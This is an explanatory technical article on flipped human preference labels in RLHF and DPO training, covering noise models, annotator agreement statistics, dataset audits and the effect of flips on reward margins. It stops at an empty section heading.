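# Flipped human preference labels and the preference-training losses that tolerate them

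## What is a flipped preference label?

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A flipped preference label marks the worse response as the better one. Standard training methods treat every label as correct, so the model learns from flipped labels in the same way as from correct ones.

A short example comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of such comparisons. The prompt is "Find the year Nebraska joined the union", and the two responses are "1867" and "What year?". The human annotator preferred "1867", but an automatic labeller in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), built from simple rules that never check facts, picked "What year?".

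| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1867 | What year? |
| Reversed label | What year? | 1867 |

Both rows are well-formed preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Nothing in the lower row shows that its label is wrong. The error is visible only because a human label for the same pair exists, and a training set typically has only one label per pair.

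### From comparisons to a reward

For the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so anyone training for harmlessness has to treat the picked response as the rejected one. The workers also rated how strong each preference was. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest grade and weighted the rest equally, so each remaining label records only which response was picked.

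A reward model turns such orderings into scores. It is a network, usually the language model itself with one extra layer, that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

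$y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$. The probability of this depends only on the gap between the two rewards, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 in favor of $y_1$ gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Let $y_w$ be the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The margin $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is positive when the model scores the chosen response higher and negative when it scores the rejected one higher. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(d)$ over the dataset. This loss is about 0.1 for a pair with $d = 2.2$ and about 2.3 for a pair with $d = -2.2$.

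In the older recipe, a second stage uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model (the policy, written $\pi$) so that its responses earn high rewards. Left alone, the policy would drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

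$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the problem above. The best policy takes each reference probability, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

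$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is out of the question. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, both responses in a pair share the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards. The term cancels. What remains is the log-ratio of policy to reference, multiplied by $\beta$, and it serves as a reward because any policy is the best policy for the reward that its own log-ratios define. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this implicit reward put in:

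$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad d = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made the chosen response four times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected response half as likely. Then $d = 0.1 \times \ln 8 \approx 0.21$, and the modeled probability of the recorded preference is 0.55. Raising it to 0.9 would take a combined ratio of about 3.5 billion instead of 8. A ratio that large is plausible because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, often hundreds of them.

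Reward model training and DPO thus minimise the same function of $d$ and differ only in how they compute $d$. In both, a flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, which turns $d$ into $-d$.

### The flip equation

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe annotation as two steps. The annotator first forms a true preference, with the randomness that Bradley-Terry allows. Something then reverses the label with some probability: a lapse of attention, say, or deliberate tampering with the data. Let $p$ be the chance that the true preference favours a given response, $q$ the chance that the recorded label favours it, and $\varepsilon$ the chance of a reversal. A label can favour the response in two ways, as a true preference that survived or as the opposite preference that flipped:

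$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $q = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$.

Suppose that in 100 annotations, the annotator truly prefers the higher-reward response in 90 and the lower-reward response in 10. Flips reverse 18 labels in the first group and 2 in the second, so the dataset has 74 labels for the higher-reward response and 26 for the lower-reward one. Of those 26 labels, 18 are flips and 8 record the annotator's true preference. The other 2 flips are hidden among the 74 labels that agree with the reward.

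Rearranging the equation gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$, so flips pull every probability towards one half. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the distance from one half shrinks to 0.6 of its original size, and $q$ never exceeds 0.8, however large the reward gap. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the label carries no information, and above that it picks the wrong response more often than the right one.

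That ceiling is why Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early version of the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained game-playing and simulated robot agents on human comparisons of short video clips. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero as the gap grows. They reasoned that human raters keep making some errors even on the most obvious pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this is the flip equation with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain the choice of 10%, and fits the constant to data instead.

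The number of labels that count as flips depends on which values $p$ can take. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation but assumes that the true preference always favours the better response, so $p = 1$. Under that assumption, all 26 dissenting labels in the count above are flips, and the flip rate is 0.26 instead of 0.2.

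### What can pass for a flip

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons, includes a simulated annotator with a separate setting for each kind of imperfection. One constant controls how random its choices are, a threshold makes it answer "equally preferable" when two rewards are close, and a mistake probability sets how often it reverses its final answer. A researcher can turn on the reversals and leave everything else perfect. Researchers can't control human annotators this way, and three ordinary situations produce labels that look just like flips.

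People may label the same pair differently on different days when the two responses are close in quality. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same response again in 17 of the 29 pairs where they had first called it "slightly better", and in 34 of the 46 where they had called it "much better". Some of the other answers may have changed to "about the same". The Bradley-Terry model predicts such changes for close pairs. If two rewards differ by 0.4, the probability $p$ of preferring the higher-reward response is about 0.6, so a person judging the pair twice will give opposite answers 48% of the time without making a mistake on either day. The 12 changes among the "much better" pairs are harder to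 explain by closeness, and some may well be mistakes.

Ties cause trouble when annotators have no way to record them. In HH-RLHF, one user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both candidate responses were clarifying questions: "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset lists the first as chosen. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on this data, and the average margin for the pair was 0.0027, practically zero. Some projects rule out ties on purpose. The annotation guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) require each annotator to pick one of two reports and use a majority vote of at least three people to handle the ambiguity.

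Annotators often declare ties when they are allowed to. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of annotations in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, are ties, and excludes them from training. When an annotator has to choose between two equally good responses, the choice is not a flip, because there was no preference to reverse. In the equation, $p = 0.5$ for such a pair, so $q = 0.5$ whatever $\varepsilon$ is. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) instead account for the tie through the label's reliability, which amounts to setting $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for that pair. This also gives $q = 0.5$, so the two descriptions cannot be told apart from the labels alone.

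Annotators also disagree because they want different things. A MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators split, and each label correctly records its annotator's preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that over 75% involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. If 60% of annotators want the short answer, then $p = 0.6$ for an annotator drawn at random, and $\varepsilon$ may be zero. In that case, a method that "corrects" the minority labels removes the real preferences of the other 40%.

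### One rate, many rates, or a direction

The simplest flip process flips each label in the dataset with the same probability $\varepsilon$. An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button, equally often on easy and hard pairs, produces flips of this kind. Much of the early work on robust losses assumes this process.

Xu and colleagues object that the chance of an annotation error very likely depends on what the annotator is reading. Long responses, for instance, take more effort to compare. They give each pair its own flip probability, $\varepsilon_x$, which replaces $\varepsilon$ in the equation. These probabilities can vary widely without changing the average. Suppose half the pairs have $\varepsilon_x = 0.05$, the other half have $\varepsilon_x = 0.35$, and $p = 0.9$ throughout. The dataset's flip rate is 0.2 and its average $q$ is 0.74, exactly as in the single-rate example, but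 $q$ is 0.86 on the first half and 0.62 on the second. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates a related pattern in labels that state which of two preference pairs is stronger, reversing the label more often when the two pairs are closer in strength.

A pair-dependent probability can still be even-handed between the two responses. Xu and colleagues build theirs from quantities such as the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in length, which stay the same when the responses trade places. Directional flips are different, because their chance depends on which response is truly better. Take a long and a short response, and let $p$ be the true chance of preferring the long one. If flips hit 5% of true preferences for the long response but 25% of those for the short one, then

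$$q = 0.95\,p + 0.25\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.5$ this gives $q = 0.6$, so the dataset shows a preference for length even though people were evenly divided. Flips that are equally likely in either direction would leave 0.5 unchanged. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a directional bias that comes from the state annotators are in while they work and can affect many of them at once. In its worked example, the bias moves a pair from 0.50 to 0.53, which is small for one pair but adds up when it recurs across a whole class of prompts.

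One suspicious pair in the UltraFeedback dataset is consistent with a bias towards length. The prompt asks for a text to be classified by topic. The rejected response gives the right category and a short explanation. The chosen response gives the same category, then adds problems that the prompt didn't ask about and gets several of them wrong. *RE-PO* (2025), a training method that estimates how far to trust each label, assigns this one a confidence of about 0.037. It would take many pairs leaning the same way to show that the labels are biased towards length.

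Asymmetry in flip rates is harmless when the rate depends only on whether the better response is listed first or second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any model scoring a pair by a difference of rewards, the expected loss is the same as if the order were shuffled and every label had the same, averaged chance of being flipped. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and none of those labels are flipped but half of the others are, the averaged rate is 10%. Shuffling helps much less with the paper's motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, because that bias follows the answer to its new position.

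### Notation

The symbols below have the same meaning throughout. In a loss, $p$ and $q$ refer to the response recorded as chosen, so the model's estimate of $p$ is $\sigma(d)$.

| Symbol | Meaning | Variants in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | chance that the true preference favours a given response | fixed at 1 by Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| $q$ | chance that the recorded label favours it | |
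| $\varepsilon$ | flip rate, equal for every pair | $\eta$ in Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| $\varepsilon_x$ | flip probability of a particular pair | $1 - w$ in Luo and colleagues, where $w$ is the label's reliability |
| $d$ | margin: reward of the chosen response minus reward of the rejected one | $\Delta$ in Wang, Liu and colleagues; Luo and colleagues use $d$ for a margin that ignores the label |
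| $\beta$ | price of moving away from the reference policy | in Lee and colleagues, how consistently the annotator picks the higher reward |

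## How often are human preference labels wrong, and on which pairs?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses typically pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. The rate at which they disagree can differ from the share of wrong labels, because annotators can disagree without either being wrong, and they can also agree on the worse response. Papers on robust training nevertheless often quote the disagreement rate as the share of wrong labels. Measuring the flip rate directly would take a trusted answer for every pair, which preference datasets rarely include.

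### How often annotators agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an OpenAI summarisation project in which most comparisons went to a single labeller. To check agreement, the researchers drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's work from a shared pool. They also labelled some pairs themselves. OpenAI had trained the labellers on shared examples and kept those whose choices matched its own. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, excluding pairs on which either person was indifferent. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time, about as often as two researchers did on that subset.

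*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports similar rates over a much wider range of prompts. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening did not lead to higher agreement.

Anthropic vetted the HH-RLHF labels less closely. It chose crowdworkers by spot-checking how well they wrote, and largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Its researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' and agreed about 63% of the time, a rate that *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls poor.

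Agreement rates in later projects mostly fall in the same range. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, employed students and gave them a list of key features to consider for each prompt. The students agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four labels per pair and compared each annotator with the others. Agreement averaged 67.0%.

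People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In the 75 repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, but this rate is no higher than many of the agreement rates between different people, so some of the disagreement between annotators may come from individuals changing their own answers.

### From disagreement to error

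Suppose that every pair has one better response and that each annotator independently picks the worse one with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because either person's mistake is enough to produce a disagreement.

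The formula assumes that both people are equally likely to be wrong. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers, so if the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. When two workers both fall for a fake address, they agree with each other, and their shared mistake lowers the estimated error rate.

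The assumption that one response is simply better causes the most trouble. If annotators differ in taste, the same agreement rate can arise with few flips or none. In the notation of the flip equation, agreement of 73% fixes only $q$, the chance that the recorded label favours the more popular response. Treating all pairs as alike, it comes to about 0.84, and several combinations of $p$ and $\varepsilon$ produce it:

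| True preference for the more popular response ($p$) | Flip rate ($\varepsilon$) | Agreement between two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 73% |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 73% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 73% |

### The "20% to 40%" figure

The most common estimate of label noise is that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, meaning their labels contradict a ground truth such as an expert's choice. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) give this range in the abstract of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They collected rates from earlier papers rather than measuring the share themselves. Their table has only one entry for human judgments of language-model output, a range of 19% to 37%.

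That range matches the disagreement in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where 58 people compared six models' answers to 80 questions. On the first turn, two people chose the same winner 81% of the time when both chose one, so they disagreed 19% of the time. When ties counted as a third possible verdict, they agreed 63% of the time and disagreed 37%. Gao and colleagues describe the annotators as crowd workers, but most were graduate students, and the original paper treats them as experts. These figures compare the annotators' verdicts with each other, not with a separate ground truth.

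The upper figure therefore includes cases in which one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner, which is not really a reversed label. The lower figure is a fairer basis, and by the formula above it implies an error rate of about 11%, even if every disagreement was a mistake. The other entries for language tasks show how often reward models or AI judges disagree with the reference labels, from 15% to just over 41%. If people supplied the reference labels, those rates include both machine and human mistakes. The 20% to 40% range fairly summarizes how much different judges disagree, but it does not measure how often labels are flipped.

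### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that most disagreement reflects taste, studied individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

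They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% and 24%.

The last category is the most likely source of flips, because one annotator may miss a mistake that another catches. Multiplying its share by the share of diverging pairs gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This figure can't be used as an estimate of the flip rate, because some annotators will have seen the mistake and cared less about it, which would make the true rate lower. On other pairs, every annotator will have missed the mistake, so there is no disagreement to count. Wrong clicks also can't be detected from the text of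 the responses.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports similar results from a smaller re-annotation of HH-RLHF. Among pairs with low agreement, it attributes 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to mislabelling. In one of the clear mistakes, from a conversation about dating, the user likes the idea of board games and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response goes on about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Most readers would agree that this label is wrong, so clear mistakes like it are probably rarer among pairs with low agreement. That is a reason not to take the 2% as a rate for the whole dataset.

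Differences in taste can explain a disagreement only if the annotators have stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't. The researchers looked at cases where one person had scored two very similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people give scores from 0 to 100 instead of comparing pairs. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

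In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The difference in ratings is systematic, so adding more annotators of the same kind would not average it out.

This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because consistent annotators may still be too strict. Annotators who score nearly everything close to 100 also have little room to be inconsistent, so the way inconsistency is measured could explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, but their result shows that a harm label can depend heavily on which annotators a project keeps.

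### Audits of HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audits HH-RLHF for individual labels that seem wrong, using an open reward model whose training data included HH-RLHF. Even after training on these labels, the model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Because the reward model could be mistaken, the study also used GPT-4 Turbo to label each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as the human did both before and after training on HH-RLHF. They matched on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the other way both times, which make up 18% of the dataset. In a further 8% of pairs, the reward model went from agreeing with the human to disagreeing during training, and GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human label on 47% of these. Both models therefore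 contradict the human label on at most 16% of all pairs.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found a similar error rate using a different method. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and measured how much seeing each neighbour's label changed a language model's confidence in the original label. They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the pair and the neighbour that contradicted it most, and asked it whether either label was wrong. Gemini judged 14.9% of randomly chosen training pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs to be mislabelled. Among training pairs that the neighbour test had flagged as suspicious, the rate was 32.4%. Some of these labels favoured a harmful instruction over a safe refusal.

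Not all faulty pairs have flipped labels. When Song and colleagues cleaned the flagged training data, they reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in which both responses were bad. If the faults among random pairs have the same mix, about 11% of the training labels are flipped.

The judge's reliability limits how far we can trust this estimate. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 re-judged the test pairs, any two of the three judges agreed on 60% to 68% of them, and all three agreed on 48%. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Seeing a contradictory neighbour may also make a judge more likely to call a label wrong. Neither audit collected new human labels, and language models may share preferences that people do not have.

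Still, the results show that disagreement with human labels can be much more common than error. Three other models, asked to choose between the responses, disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the test pairs, the same rate as Anthropic's researchers in 2022. The judge called labels wrong at about half that rate.

### What predicts a wrong or unstable label

The best-supported finding is that labels are less reliable when the two responses are close in quality. OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one was a human-written reference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the same pattern when one person judges the same pair repeatedly. Much of this inconsistency could be the ordinary randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with no flipped labels. But agreement among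 the OpenAI researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Many of their initial differences were evidently not firm matters of taste, although some people may have simply deferred to a colleague.

If agreement is a fair guide to difficulty, some comparisons are also measurably harder than others. Across the 11 task types in *HREF*, agreement ranges from 59.5% to 74.3%. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone, but only 61.7% when a single preference had to cover both. Preferences also depend on whether people rate responses or rank them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that people's separate ratings of two responses disagreed with their direct ranking in 60% of comparisons. Unrelated choices between two options would disagree only half the time, so this figure probably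 includes pairs with equal ratings.

The MultiPref analysis shows that response length drives disagreement between annotators, but those annotators differed over how much detail they wanted, which is evidence about taste rather than mistakes. Xu and colleagues assume that long responses are harder to compare and therefore lead to more labeling mistakes.

There is less evidence that confident wording leads to wrong labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, list it with length as a superficial cue that corrupts labels, but they cite earlier work and measure neither effect. Song and colleagues found HelpSteer2 responses with top ratings despite invented citations and wrong dates. They suggest a similar cause, that raters may favour fluent, well-formatted text, but they did not test this.

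Another hypothesis is that fatigue makes annotators mislabel pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes tests for the effects of annotators' state but contains no measurements of annotators. According to the paper, preference datasets usually lack the records of time on task, breaks and workload that outsiders would need to check the idea.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. The wording of the item mattered more. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of annotators' paired scores differed by over 30 points. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

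### Labels from AI judges

Researchers often test robust losses on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. Such judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 matched the human choice 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the pooled verdict of three models matched the human choice on 74 of 100 pairs. AI judges also agree with people less on close pairs. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% when one model was far stronger.

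AI judges have their own kinds of error. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the two answers swapped places. Random ordering evens out a position bias, as it does with human annotators, but not a preference for long answers or for the judge's own style. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, although the data were too limited to establish self-preference as the cause. Because one judge may label an entire dataset, such a bias can recur on every pair where it applies.

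## What do flipped pairs do to a reward model or a DPO policy?

Reward models and DPO policies get measurably worse when researchers flip every training label with the same probability. In theory, such flips should do little harm if the flip rate is below one half, because they pull $q$ towards one half but never past it. A flexible model with unlimited data learns the margin that reproduces $q$, which still has the right sign.

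### Smaller margins, same order

The margin that reproduces $q$ is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $p = 0.9$, clean labels give a margin of 2.20, while 20% flips lower $q$ to 0.74 and the margin to 1.05. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for reward models and for DPO. In their simulation of a single pair with a fresh noisy label at every step, the plain reward model settled near a probability of 0.8 under 20% flips and 0.6 under 40%. Clean labels would have pushed it towards 1.

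The shrinkage is uneven, and the clearest pairs lose the most:

| True preference ($p$) | Margin from clean labels | Margin with 20% flips | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

This unevenness creates an exception to the rule that flips preserve order. Suppose four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 4.5, 4.4, 2.2 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With unlimited labels, 20% of them flipped, the model scores A 1.35 above D. It scores B 1.05 above C and C 1.05 above D, which puts B 2.09 above D and therefore above A. The compared pairs keep their order, but A and B, which annotators never compared, are reversed.

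Smaller margins matter even when the responses are ranked correctly. In DPO, the margin determines how far the policy moves from its reference, so flips leave the policy closer to that reference. In reinforcement learning, smaller reward differences count for less against the KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores vary little across the policy's responses. Halving every reward difference cuts the variance of those scores to a quarter.

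Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the shrinkage by randomly swapping 0% to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and training two kinds of reward model for one epoch. The average margin on held-out pairs halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 33% for Gemma-2-2B (two billion). The formula predicts halving at about 19% when $p = 0.9$ and at about 25% for pairs close to even, and both predictions fall between the two measurements.

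Swapping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's preference accuracy by only 0.9 points, but its rankings changed more than this suggests. It disagreed with the model trained on the original labels on 11% of held-out pairs at 10% swaps and on 20% at 30% swaps. Any two training runs would disagree on some pairs, but the increase means that flips were changing the order of responses. With unlimited data, flips could not change the order within compared pairs.

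### Flips use up data

If each of $N$ labels on the same question is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by $(1-2\varepsilon)N$ on average, while the random variation in that margin stays on the order of $\sqrt{N}$. Getting as clear a signal as clean labels give therefore takes at least $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. This factor is 2.8 at 20% flips, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. By this measure, 100,000 pairs are equivalent to at most 36,000 clean pairs at 20% flips and 4,000 at 40%.

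Luo and colleagues simulated a linear reward, in which the direction of the learned weights determines every ranking. With unlimited data and symmetric features, uniform flips would not change this direction. With 2,000 or 8,000 pairs, the angle between DPO's direction and the true one averaged about 22 degrees across flip rates from 10% to 40%, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the correct labels.

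Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find the same factor for DPO and two related losses, and prove a guarantee for finite training. Their model reads a statement and chooses between two answer tokens. The statements' final-layer embeddings form two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer, and each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$. The number $\gamma$ measures how tightly the clusters are packed, and $m$ is the number of embedding dimensions. With high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

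$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \qquad\text{when}\qquad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The flip rate appears only in the condition. Up to the threshold, the bound on errors is the same as for clean labels, and more data or tighter clusters move the threshold closer to one half. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the expected error rises to 50%, roughly in a straight line.

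The proof assumes at least 25 pairs, at least 64 dimensions, and clusters that are far enough apart. It also assumes that training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. These conditions exclude responses longer than one token and training runs long enough for the model to memorise its data.

Im and Li tested the prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express one trait or its opposite. The embeddings of opposing statements were much further apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy on the first trait fell only at a higher flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both traits better and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model did worse at both. The same flip rate can therefore harm one model more than another trained on the same data.

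### The gradient on contradicted pairs

The loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ has a gradient of size $1 - \sigma(d)$ with respect to the margin $d$. This is 0.1 at $d = 2.2$ and 0.9 at $d = -2.2$, so the gradient is nine times as large for a pair that the model strongly ranks against its label as for one that it strongly ranks in line with its label. Once a model has learned the general preference, flipped pairs tend to have negative margins.

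If two of ten similar pairs are flipped and the model scores the truly better response 2.2 higher in each pair, the eight correct labels pull the reward gap up with a total strength of $8 \times 0.1 = 0.8$, and the two flipped labels pull it down with $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. The gap therefore shrinks until the two pulls balance at 1.6 each. The gap is then 1.39, and the model gives the better response a probability of 0.8. When pairs share their features, this imbalance only shrinks the margin, as described above.

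Flipped labels do harm through features that appear in only one pair, such as an unusual phrase, because no correctly labeled pair counteracts what the model learns about those features. A model with enough capacity can lower its loss by memorizing which response won each pair, and with one label per pair the loss keeps falling whether the label is right or wrong.

At the start of DPO training, the policy equals its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, 0.5. A large weight later in training doesn't guarantee that DPO will reverse the model's ordering of a pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that when the model initially gave the rejected response the higher probability, DPO rarely reversed the order before it began to overfit. Training mostly widened the margins of pairs that the model already ordered as labeled.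 Flipped pairs can still distort what the model learns from features they share with other pairs, even if their own order never changes.

Pairs whose labels a model contradicts seem to hurt training. According to *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), training on the UltraFeedback pairs with high validation loss lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Those pairs may be correctly labeled but too difficult for the model. In HH-RLHF, wrong labels are a more likely explanation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues improved the reward model by reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest average margins, which is hard to explain if most of those labels were right.

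### When memorisation sets in

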